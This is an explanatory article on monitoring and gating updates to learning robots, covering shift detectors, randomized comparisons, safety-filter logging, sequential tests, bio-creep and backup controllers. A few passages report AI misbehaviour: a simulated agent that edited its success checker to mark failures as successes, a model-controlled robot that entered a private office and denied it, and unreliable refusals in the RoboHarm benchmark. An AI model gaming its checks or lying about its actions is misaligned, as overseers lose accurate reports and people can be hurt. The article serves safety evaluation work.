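An alarm means something has changed, but many changes are harmless. For example, repainting a shop alters every camera image, and an update that makes a robot pass further from people alters its movements. Before rolling back an update, engineers need to know whether the robots have become more dangerous and, if so, whether the update is the cause.

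### Unfamiliar conditions and unsafe outcomes

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, illustrate the difference with a standard simulated problem, in which a cart has to balance a pole by moving left and right. They trained a small network to do this, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and averaged 100 simulations of each setting. A run was safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety margin is the smallest gap to either limit:

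ρ = min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|), taking the lowest value over the 20 steps

Here θ is the pole's angle and x is the cart's position. In many settings, the motion became very unlike that in training while the margin stayed high, so an alarm for unfamiliar motion would have gone off when nothing was wrong. The network handled different pole masses but tended to do worse in stronger gravity and with poles in one range of lengths.

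A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and miss a harmful change. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied software that detects abusive comments. Their monitors of specific risks, such as abuse aimed at particular groups, detected problems that a monitor of overall change in the text missed. Similarly, a robot's camera could show much the same shop all week while the few scenes with a child near the arm become more dangerous.

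Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts the safety margin directly, without measuring familiarity. It uses the last five states to predict the next five, calculates the margin, and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. The allowance grows when recent predictions have overestimated the margin. The monitor also trains extra predictors on the situations it predicted badly.

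They tested it on two simulated cars, one avoiding walls and one avoiding other vehicles. The table compares it with the same kind of prediction without the allowance or the extra training:

| Unfamiliar condition | Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 distance readings missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
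| | Full monitor | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy distance readings | Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | Full monitor | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | Full monitor | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full monitor missed few violations, but about four in ten of its alarms in traffic were false. It also used the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, which a physical robot would not have.

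The allowance's guarantee holds however conditions change, but only as a long-run average. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the guaranteed share of steps in which the true margin is at least as large as the monitor assumes is 90% minus 0.105/(0.005T), where T is the number of steps. For a 200-step run, that is only 79.5%, and getting within one percentage point of 90% takes 2,100 steps. The errors can also cluster where they matter most. In the experiments, measured performance dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

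The driving networks stayed fixed during these tests. Lin and colleagues say the method also applies to systems that learn while they operate, but they leave testing this to future work. Even in such a system, correctly predicting a collision would not show whether an update had made collisions more likely.

### Separating the policy from its surroundings

Suppose incidents occur in 1.0% of episodes when a shop's robots enter service. The shop then gets busier, the robots update, and the rate rises to 1.8%. Anyone with only those two numbers might blame the update. But when engineers run the frozen reference policy in the busier shop, it has incidents in 2.5% of episodes:

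| | Original surroundings | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Updated policy | not measured | 1.8% |

The total change splits into two parts:

1.8 − 1.0 = (2.5 − 1.0) + (1.8 − 2.5)

The first bracket is the effect of the new surroundings on the unchanged policy, a rise of 1.5 percentage points. The second is the effect of the update in those surroundings, a fall of 0.7 points. Rolling back the update would therefore cause seven more incidents per 1,000 episodes. But an incident rate of 1.8% may still be too dangerous, in which case the robots should stop working in the busy shop even though the update helped.

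The reverse case is easier to miss. Suppose the shop gets quieter and the incident rate falls from 1.0% to 0.7%, so no alarm goes off. If the reference policy would have had incidents in only 0.4% of episodes under the same conditions, the update has made them 75% more common. When the crowds return, the worse policy will face harder conditions.

Engineers would also need the figure missing from the table, the updated policy's rate in the original surroundings, before sending the update to quieter shops. If that rate were 1.4%, the update would have made the robots safer in a crowd (−0.7 points) but more dangerous in a quiet shop (+0.4 points), and neither figure alone would describe the update's effect.

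### Running both versions at once

To fill in the table, engineers need the reference policy's incident rates in the current environment. The most direct way to measure them is to run the reference and updated policies during the same period and choose at random which one controls each episode.

Random assignment matters because people rarely leave an old version on typical robots. If the reference policy stays on machines at quiet sites, it will look safer than it is. Randomizing by episode also keeps lasting differences between robots, such as worn grippers, from biasing the comparison, because each robot runs both versions. If engineers instead assign each robot a single version, 14,700 episodes from 96 robots may provide far less information than 14,700 independent episodes.

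The share of episodes given to the reference policy affects how long the trial lasts and how many people are at risk. The table shows the two cases above, with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference in the direction tested and a 90% chance of finding the real one. Extra incidents are those that would not have happened if every episode had used the safer version.

| True rates | Share on reference policy | Episodes needed | Extra incidents |
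|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 2.5%, updated 1.8% | 50% | 14,700 | 51 |
| Reference 2.5%, updated 1.8% | 10% | 46,000 | 32 |
| Reference 0.4%, updated 0.7% | 50% | 20,800 | 31 |
| Reference 0.4%, updated 0.7% | 10% | 45,300 | 122 |

Keeping a small share of robots on the reference policy is cautious only if the update is good. With a bad update, most robots run the worse version throughout the long trial, causing four times as many extra incidents as an even split would. A sequential test could end the trial early when the difference is large.

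With Yu and colleagues' 96 robots, the shortest trial in the table would take about ten hours. A fleet that received a new version every 23 minutes would run more than 25 versions in that time, so the trial would measure the average effect of those versions. To judge a single update, engineers would have to keep it unchanged throughout the trial. They would also have to keep robots running different versions from interfering with each other, because one robot's hesitation can cause another to collide.

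No one should run enough trials to produce dozens of extra incidents if an incident could seriously injure someone. Engineers can instead compare near misses, use soft obstacles in a closed area, or keep people out of reach. These trials are safer but show less about how the robots behave in a crowded shop.

### Correcting for exposure

When a side-by-side trial is too slow or too dangerous, engineers can estimate how many incidents the old policy would have had from its record. They multiply each kind of exposure by its old incident rate and add the results:

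expected incidents = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

Here n is the number of opportunities of one kind in the new period, and r is the old rate for that kind. Suppose the robots used to have 4 incidents per 1,000 passes near people and 1 per 1,000 grasps:

| Per 10,000 episodes | Passes near people | Grasps | Expected incidents | Actual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| After | 50,000 | 20,000 | 220 | 180 |

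The actual count is 82% of the expected count, which suggests that the update made the robots safer. The side-by-side comparison shows a larger improvement, because the reference policy would have had 250 incidents in the busy shop, not 220. Perhaps people in a crowd step back less readily, which would make each pass more dangerous than before, and a count of passes doesn't measure that danger.

Exposure correction fails when the policy controls its own exposure. Suppose the shop is no busier, but passes rise from 20,000 to 50,000 because the update sends the robots on a shorter route through the customers. The calculation gives the same 82%, although the update has raised incidents from 100 to 180. Engineers should therefore correct only for factors outside the robot's control, such as the number of customers or the jobs it receives. Routes, speeds and extra grasps after a failed attempt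 are part of its behaviour, and a randomized trial that compares incidents per episode includes their effects in the effect of the update.

### Tests that ignore harmless change

Some change detectors are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* describes the test behind Schirmer and colleagues' monitor. The test assigns each outcome a loss from 0 to 1, based on how bad it was, and raises an alarm only when the average loss has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance. It needs the true outcomes of at least some cases, though these can arrive late. The data can keep changing, as long as the cases are independent.

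Of the distortions applied to handwritten digits in the paper's image experiments, shifting was arguably the mildest to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier beyond the tolerance. Of three levels of fog added to photographs, only the thickest did so.

For robots, the loss could be 1 for an episode with an incident and 0 otherwise, but rare incidents make the original rate hard to estimate precisely. With 1,000 episodes, a standard bound for any loss between 0 and 1 puts the upper limit on the original rate about 3.9 points above the measured rate, a gap almost four times as large as an incident rate of 1.0%. Even a bound suited to rare events would need about 27,000 episodes to narrow the gap to 0.1 points. The test also compares the present with the past, so with a tolerance of 0.5 points it would eventually raise an alarm in the busy shop, where the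 update had helped. Comparing with reference robots running at the same time would avoid that alarm.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tested a similar idea on a physical drone and a physical grasping arm. They train a policy in many environments and calculate a limit on how poorly it should perform on average. If it performs too poorly in new environments to be consistent with that limit, the detector reports a harmful shift. It can also report that conditions are no worse than in training, or that the result is inconclusive. The drone met stronger wind and different amounts of clutter, and the arm met objects with unfamiliar shapes or positions. The detector needed only a handful of trials and did not flag changes that left performance unaffected.

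How engineers define the cost determines which changes the detector ignores. For the drone, the cost can reflect how close it came to an obstacle. For an arm, the cost can be 0 if the arm lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't, but the detector would then ignore an arm that still lifted objects but had started to crush them.

The limit on the average cost is

average training cost + √{[D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)}

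where m is the number of training environments, δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong, and D measures how far training moved the policy from its starting point. With 10,000 environments and δ at 1%, the square root is at least 0.033 even if D is zero. A robot with incidents in 1.0% of training episodes would therefore have a limit of at least 4.3%, and a rise to 2.5% would not break it. The method works better for large rises in common costs. The limit also applies to one trained policy, so engineers would need a new one after each update.

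### Finding the cause of a harmful change

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use two monitors to find out why a model's predictions have become unreliable. One monitor tracks only the inputs. The other compares each prediction with the true outcome and checks whether the errors still look like earlier ones. If the inputs have changed, the second monitor adjusts the earlier record by giving each old case the weight

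w(x) = g(x) / f(x)

where f is how common input x used to be and g is how common it is now. If crowded scenes have become three times as common, each old crowded scene counts three times as much. The second monitor then bets against the adjusted record, much as an e-process does. The two alarms together suggest a cause:

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The mix of inputs changed, and the adjustment accounts for it |
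| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the adjustment to work |
| No alarm | Alarm | Similar inputs now lead to different outcomes |

On medical spending data, a standard monitor raised an alarm after a harmless change in the mix of people, while WATCH adjusted to the change and did not raise one. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect it across three data sets. The test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* took 537 to 803. Both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The gap was much smaller when both were allowed about one false alarm per 20,000 observations, with WATCH taking 102 to 156 observations and the other test taking 111 to 193.

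Prinster and colleagues used tabular data and images, not robots, and the models they monitored did not update. On a robot that learns, an update and a freshly waxed floor both change what happens in a given scene, so both would produce the last row of the table. WATCH tests for errors becoming smaller as well as larger, so an improvement could trigger an alarm. A corrected version of the paper adds the assumption that new observations may depend on earlier ones but not on their order. A robot's learning could violate this assumption, because the order of its tasks can affect what it forgets.

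Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, used separate monitors to distinguish a failing sensor from a new place. They simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway using a network that estimates its position and heading from camera images. A failing camera should change the images but not the spread of the estimates, whereas a new airport should change both. Over 100 trials, the monitors detected the failing camera's noise after an average of 15 observations and the new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier method. Neither method raised a false alarm. They also tested the approach on a physical free-floating robot built for space research.

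An update that changed how the aircraft steered could also confuse this diagnosis, because both the images and the estimates would change and the monitors would indicate a new airport. Diagnosis from patterns of alarms works only if each cause produces a different pattern and engineers have listed the causes in advance.

### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Recording a robot's sensor data is easy, but a person may have to check whether each episode ended badly. A monitor that didn't need to know the outcomes would be very useful, but it can't work without further assumptions.

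Suppose a robot's camera shows the same scenes in two shops. In one the floor is dry, and in the other an invisible film of wax makes the robot slide into people. A monitor that receives only the images raises alarms equally often in both shops, because its data are the same. If engineers limit false alarms in the dry shop to 5%, the monitor will detect the danger in the waxed shop at most 5% of the time. A larger network or more images would not change this. Adding wheel-slip readings might help, but some other hazard might not affect them.

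Label-free methods therefore assume that some visible signal tracks the hidden harm. Schirmer and colleagues, whose monitor watches classifiers that adapt to new data, use the model's own uncertainty. Engineers first use labelled data to choose a cutoff above which a prediction counts as suspect. For a simple right-or-wrong score, the monitor then reasons roughly as follows:

error rate now ≥ share of suspect predictions now − share that were suspect but correct originally

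If 2% of predictions were originally suspect but correct, and 8% are suspect now, at least 6% should be wrong. This holds if suspect-but-correct predictions have not become more common, or if enough confident mistakes offset the increase. Dim light could break this assumption by lowering a network's confidence in answers that are still right, and the monitor would then report harm that hadn't happened.

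In Schirmer and colleagues' image tests, the assumption held in most cases after a short warm-up, but it failed throughout one test of an unadapted model under severe noise. The monitor also detected a case in which adaptation had made a model give every image the same label. But for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal and the alarm failed under severe changes. Checking the assumption on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to do without.

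Disagreement between two models is another possible signal. Whenever they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so

error rate of model A ≥ disagreement rate − error rate of model B

If models A and B disagree in 6% of scenes about whether a robot's path is clear, and B is wrong in at most 2% of scenes, then A is wrong in at least 4%. But engineers need labels to know that B is still that accurate in the new surroundings. Agreement doesn't prove safety either, because two models trained on the same recordings may both miss a glass door.

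A few labels can replace these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine-made labels with a small number of true ones:

estimated rate = machine's rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − machine's rate) on checked cases

Suppose a vision model reports incidents in 5.0% of 15,000 episodes. In another 1,000 episodes, chosen at random, it reports incidents in 52 and human reviewers find them in 22. The model overcounts by 30 episodes in 1,000, or 3.0 points, so the corrected estimate is 2.0%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is inaccurate, though a worse model makes it less precise. The checked episodes must be typical of the rest, so the correction will be wrong if staff check only episodes that someone complained about.

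The combined method had a modest benefit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used one true label for every 15 machine-made ones. In an image task, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using true labels alone. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never raised an alarm. In a test with a language model, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530, and stronger labelling models made it earlier still. Zhang and colleagues name robotics as future work.

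### Records that a safety filter has altered

True labels can still mislead if the record attaches them to the wrong action. Suppose a policy commands a fast swing near a person 1,000 times. A safety filter replaces 990 of these commands with a stop and misses ten, and four of the ten hit the person:

| How the record assigns outcomes | Swings | Hits | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the action the policy proposed | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
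| To the action the robot carried out | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The first row shows how often people get hurt when the policy proposes a swing and this filter is working. An engineer who mistook that for the danger of the swing itself would conclude that the policy was harmless, and a critic network trained on it would rate the swing as nearly safe. If someone later relaxed the filter, the policy could make a movement that had hit people in 40% of the cases where it was carried out. The 40% figure is rough because the ten missed cases may not be typical, but it is a far better estimate of the swing's danger than 0.4%.

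Task rewards can go wrong in the same way. If the filter steers the arm around the person and the robot finishes its job, careless logging attaches the success to the swing that the policy proposed. The next update then makes the policy propose more swings. If the filter stops the arm and the job fails, careless logging may instead count the failure against the policy, even though the filter caused it.

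A robot's errors can outlast the episode that produced them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety in systems that use world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat carrying out an action and learning from it as separate stages so that they can trace how an error in one stage persists through later updates. In their example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and takes it, and a delay leaves too little time to stop. What the robot then observes may distort its later learning.

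To distinguish these causes, robots need to log the proposed action, the action carried out, the reason for any replacement, and the version of the filter. A model of how movements affect people should learn from the actions carried out. A forecast of incidents with the filter in place can use the proposed actions, but it becomes invalid when the filter changes. For the same reason, robots in a side-by-side trial should all use the same filter. Robots should log human takeovers in the same way, so that a success after an operator takes control isn't counted as the policy's.

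Even a perfect log doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had taken the replaced action. Engineers can estimate this in simulation, but they should keep predicted collisions separate from real ones.

### Deciding what counts as worse

People can agree on an update's measured effects and still disagree about whether it is an improvement. Suppose an update halves minor bumps from 10 to 5 per 1,000 episodes but doubles injuries from 0.1 to 0.2. If one injury counts as much as 10 bumps, the update reduces total harm from 11 to 7. If it counts as much as 100, total harm rises from 20 to 25. Total harm is unchanged if one injury counts as much as 50 bumps. More data would make these rates more certain, but it would not determine how much weight an injury should have.

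The average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose robots have 10 near misses per 1,000 passes, whether they are passing adults or children. An update reduces this to 5 for adults but raises it to 20 for children. If children make up 5% of the passes, the overall rate falls from 10 to 5.75 even though the rate for children doubles, so people could disagree about whether the update is an improvement.

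An update that makes a robot more cautious can still cause harm. A care robot that learns to refuse to lift anyone will never drop a patient, but a nurse may hurt their back doing the lifting instead. Whether the update counts as degradation depends on whether evaluators measure injuries to nurses as well as patients.

People need to make these choices, and to do so before they see an update's results. Otherwise a team that wants to keep the update can pick the weight that favours it. Yang and Xu guarded against this by registering their safety criterion in advance.

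The safety measure also has to be separate from the task reward. If the reward contains an error, the robot can learn unsafe behavior from it, and a monitor that uses the same score will miss that behavior. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the monitor counted violations using the same distance as the reward that trained the cars. This was reasonable for testing predictions, but if the distance had been too short, the driving network would have been trained to allow dangerously close passes, and the monitor would not have flagged them. A separate force sensor or an independently placed camera could catch an error that the reward missed.

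The measure should normally stay fixed, but if an accident reveals a harm it left out, engineers should add that harm and rescore the reference policy and the old records with the new measure. Otherwise, a rise in measured harm on the day of the change may come from the new measure alone. If the old records lack the necessary readings, engineers have to run the reference policy again.

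## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

Suppose a company has 96 robots restocking shops and another 16 at a test site, and training has produced an update that makes them work faster. Even with an agreed measure of safety, engineers have to decide whether to release the update to the fleet. Cautious engineers would freeze it, test it on a probe set, compare it with the reference policy and send it to a few robots before the rest. They would continue monitoring after the release and keep the old version ready in case they had to restore it.

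### Freezing the candidate

The version under test, or *candidate*, has to stay the same throughout, so engineers need to freeze its control parameters, memory and written rules as well as its weights.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested frozen snapshots of a robot-arm policy that kept learning. The policy had learned in simulation to move the arm to four targets without reaching its joint limits. It then adapted to one target at a time, on a physical KUKA arm or in a realistic simulation, over about 100 attempts of up to ten seconds each. After each target, the researchers saved a snapshot and tested it on that target and on others. Such tests can reveal whether the latest practice has damaged a skill.

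The test scenes should differ from the practice scenes, or the robot may pass by memorizing the scenes it practised. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 71%, so a test of this size could miss a moderate decline after an update.

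It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which is to run the candidate on the probe set's recorded scenes. Engineers can reject it at once if it commands a fast swing where a person is within reach. Candidates that pass can move on to the test robots, in an area where the robots can't hit anyone.

### Keeping the test out of the learner's reach

*Who Improves the Robot?* proposes judging updates with tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. With such access, the procedure could learn to pass the test without improving the robot. The simulated agent that saved a faulty success checker and then marked hundreds of failed attempts as successes had this kind of access.

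Engineers can also spoil a test by using it too often. Suppose training produces 20 candidates that all succeed 60% of the time, and engineers try each one in 72 trials. The best score will be about 71% on average, by luck. Choosing that candidate does no harm, but reporting an 11-point improvement would be wrong. The chosen candidate needs fresh trials, and so does one chosen for having the fewest incidents.

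Safety limits need the same protection, as Yang and Xu concluded for their simulated arm. If the learning software could raise a robot's limit on grip force, tests at the old limit would no longer apply.

Developers can also test candidate updates in a learned simulator, which is much faster than running physical trials. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues note that the value of these simulated results depends on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system being tested and covers the conditions in which that system will work. If the simulator and the candidate were trained on the same recordings, and none of them showed a wet floor, the candidate may pass the simulated tests even though the robot slips on wet floors.

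The probe set has to grow as robots meet new hazards, but scores on the larger set cannot be compared with earlier scores. *Who Improves the Robot?* proposes either retesting earlier versions on the larger set or comparing all versions on a fixed subset.

### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

If a candidate has an incident in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance that n independent trials all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

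n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If n trials pass without an incident, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. At five minutes each, that is 250 robot-hours, or about 16 hours for the 16 test robots. A test that tolerates an incident has to be longer:

| Incidents allowed | Trials needed | Robot-hours | Hours with 16 robots |
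|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 250 | 16 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 395 | 25 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 525 | 33 |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with the first row and move down after each incident, an unsafe candidate gets several chances to pass.

The test also rejects many good candidates. A candidate with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would complete 3,000 trials without an incident only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a candidate needs a rate of about 1 in 28,000. A candidate exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. As with daily significance tests, the chance of passing grows with repeated attempts, so a gate that allows unlimited attempts offers much less protection than the 95% figure suggests.

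The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Running 30 scenes 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if each scene always ends the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. Trials in an empty shop can't be used to estimate how often the robot hits people.

Engineers can save time by concentrating tests on dangerous situations. Suppose incidents happen only in crowded aisles, which account for 5% of episodes. An overall incident rate below 1 in 1,000 then requires a rate below 1 in 50 in crowded aisles, which 150 trials there without an incident would show. But this assumes that the other 95% of episodes are harmless.

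Testing alone would take too long to show that severe injuries are rare enough. Confirming a rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million trials without a severe injury, or about 28 years of non-stop work for one robot. Engineers also have to rely on physical limits, such as motors too weak to break a bone.

An old version's safety record does not automatically apply to a new version. Suppose the reference policy has completed 30,000 episodes without an incident, which puts its incident rate below 1 in 10,000. A candidate with 300 incident-free trials has only been shown to have a rate below 1 in 100, even if it is better at restocking shelves. Combining the two records would treat the policies as identical, although the update was meant to change the robot's behavior. The old record would count directly only if the two policies behaved almost identically wherever people were near.

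*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes the same difficulty in medicine, where it is called the *update problem*. A regulator that approves only the version a company submitted limits what patients gain from further learning, but approving a system that keeps learning may expose them to risks that develop later.

### Comparing two policies in fewer trials

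Engineers can compare the candidate policy directly with the reference policy by running both from the same starting scenes. Each scene gives a pair of results, so a difficult scene counts against both policies.

Researchers can typically run only 10 to 60 physical trials per setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). A conventional statistical test fixes the number of trials in advance and allows one analysis at the end. If the team adds trials and tests again, the result becomes unreliable, as it does with daily significance testing.

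Sequential comparison lets engineers make a decision after every pair of trials. A simple version uses an e-process to keep a running score, ignoring pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail. The score starts at 1, and each remaining pair multiplies it by 1.5 if the candidate won or by 0.5 if the reference policy won. Engineers can stop and declare the candidate better as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. This threshold keeps the chance of a wrong declaration at or below 5%.

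The table compares this with a conventional test planned to detect a rise in success from 60% to 80% nine times out of ten:

| Success of reference policy | Success of candidate | Pairs in the conventional test | Average pairs with betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 90 | about 70 |
| 60% | 95% | 90 | about 25 |

Most of the saving comes when the difference is larger than expected, because the conventional test has to run to the end anyway.

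To use STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method for comparing two policies, engineers choose an error rate and a maximum number of trials. The method then calculates in advance which running scores justify stopping. The test can end in favour of either policy, or without a decision if the evidence is still weak at the maximum. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, with the largest advantage when the two policies performed most similarly. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated trials.

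STEP uses only the success or failure of each trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to more informative scores and reports that they further reduce the number of trials needed. A safety test could score each trial by its smallest clearance.

Comparing policies on rare incidents still takes many episodes. If the reference policy has 1 incident per 1,000 episodes and the candidate has 3, only about 4 pairs in 1,000 end differently. The betting test would need about 6,000 pairs, or 1,000 robot-hours, to show that the candidate is worse. Sequential comparison is therefore more useful for task success and near misses than for serious harm.

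### What text tests miss

When a general-purpose language model controls the robot, asking it what it would do in a described situation takes far less work than running trials. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers match their behaviour. As part of Anthropic's fellows programme, they tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as text and in control of a simulated robot.

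The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and later denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home. The gap between text and simulation matters more for an update gate. A written description lists what is in the room, whereas a robot has to identify it using its cameras. An update that weakened the model's perception could pass every text test and still make the robot more dangerous.

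Physical tests have also found that refusals are unreliable. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlling two-armed robots received five hazardous instructions. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, the other combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials, and that model refused that task every time, so a release test that used only that instruction would have given it a perfect score. Popular AI concludes that machines need limits that don't depend on the model refusing.

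### Small allowances that add up

No finite test can prove that two incident rates are equal, so a gate has to allow some margin. Suppose it lets each update add 1% to the incident rate of the version before. After 100 updates the rate has been multiplied by

1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7

If 100 successive updates each raised a robot's failure rate by 1%, the rate would climb from 1 to 2.7 per 1,000 episodes. At one update every 23 minutes, this would take 38 hours. Testing each update more carefully would not help, because detecting the first 1% rise nine times out of ten would take about 170 million episodes on each version. Detecting the accumulated rise would take only about 11,000 episodes on each of the first and last versions.

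Medical researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug must only be shown to be not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in software that a company keeps updating, such as a program that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other.

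Two simple policies can approve updates automatically. One compares each update with the version now in use, as Yang and Xu's rule for robot agents did. The other compares it with the version that regulators first approved. Neither policy limits how often bad updates get through over time. In simulations of policies without such a limit, bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, occurred regularly.

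Comparing each update with the original version stops the allowed increases from compounding. If the gate allows an incident rate up to 10% above the original, and each update raises the rate by 1%, the tenth update exceeds the limit. But harmful updates can still pass by chance. If a company submits 100 of them and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The original version can also become too low a standard. If earlier updates have cut incidents from 1.0 to 0.4 per 1,000, an update that raises them to 1.05 is still within the limit, although it more than doubles the current rate.

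Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that control errors over the whole series of updates. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportion of bad versions among those approved and among those used as benchmarks. Both set a total allowance for the chance of a wrong approval, and each test uses part of it. In simulations, the policies controlled bio-creep and approved most of the beneficial updates that the simpler policies would have.

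These guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. They fail if the data shift over time, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval policies for that case. Robots in a shop that gets busier have the same problem. Engineers can reduce it by running the original version, the current version and the candidate during the same period, and requiring the candidate to pass its comparisons with both earlier versions.

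### An approval step inside the robot

Some robots have to adapt without waiting for a test site. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, is designing an approval step for them. Many self-adapting systems follow a loop called MAPE-K, in which software monitors the machine, analyses any change, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) adds the approval step, called Legitimate, between planning and execution.

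In one example, a robot is taking apart a used laptop and finds a screw that won't turn. The software works out the likely cause and plans a change, such as switching tools or pressing harder. The Legitimate step then tries the plan in a *digital twin*, a simulation kept in sync with the real robot, and checks it against the safety requirements. It can also trigger experiments on the robot itself. The plan goes ahead only if it is approved, and the outcome is added to the knowledge store, which other robots can share.

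The approval could still rest on a false assumption, for example about where people are standing. The design therefore includes a separate *trustworthiness checker* between the loop and the robot, which applies basic safety rules to everything the loop requests, including experiments. A ship, for instance, may have to steer a zigzag course to learn how it now handles, and the checker should allow that only with enough clear water around the ship. If the system rejects every plan it generates, people can update it by hand.

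This arrangement depends on how good its checks are. *UAMTERS* (2026), a study from the project, assesses them by *mutation analysis*, in which engineers plant faults in copies of the software and count how many the tests find. A company could test its own update gate in the same way, by submitting deliberately unsafe candidates. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) tests both the planning and the approval by generating altered routes that should force a vessel to adapt. That study described the project as still in its early phase. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) lists four robotic systems the project is working on, including a fleet of mobile robots that share a route planner.

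### Backup controllers

A candidate update can pass every test and then encounter a situation that nobody tested. To handle such situations, the *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, pairs an advanced controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler, verified backup. The advanced controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer recover. The general name for such designs is *runtime assurance*. The X-15 also had a simpler controller, but the pilot had to switch to it.

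The hard part is switching early enough. If a robot moves at speed v, takes time T to react and brakes with deceleration a, it needs a distance of

d = vT + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Reaction time | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.35 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.71 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.31 m |

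Suppose engineers set the monitor to brake when a person is 0.4 m away, which is enough for the first row. An update then raises the robot's speed to 1.5 m/s. The monitor still brakes at 0.4 m as designed, but the robot hits the person at 1.1 m/s, faster than the old version ever moved. The monitor should instead calculate the distance from the current speed and allow for the person walking towards the robot.

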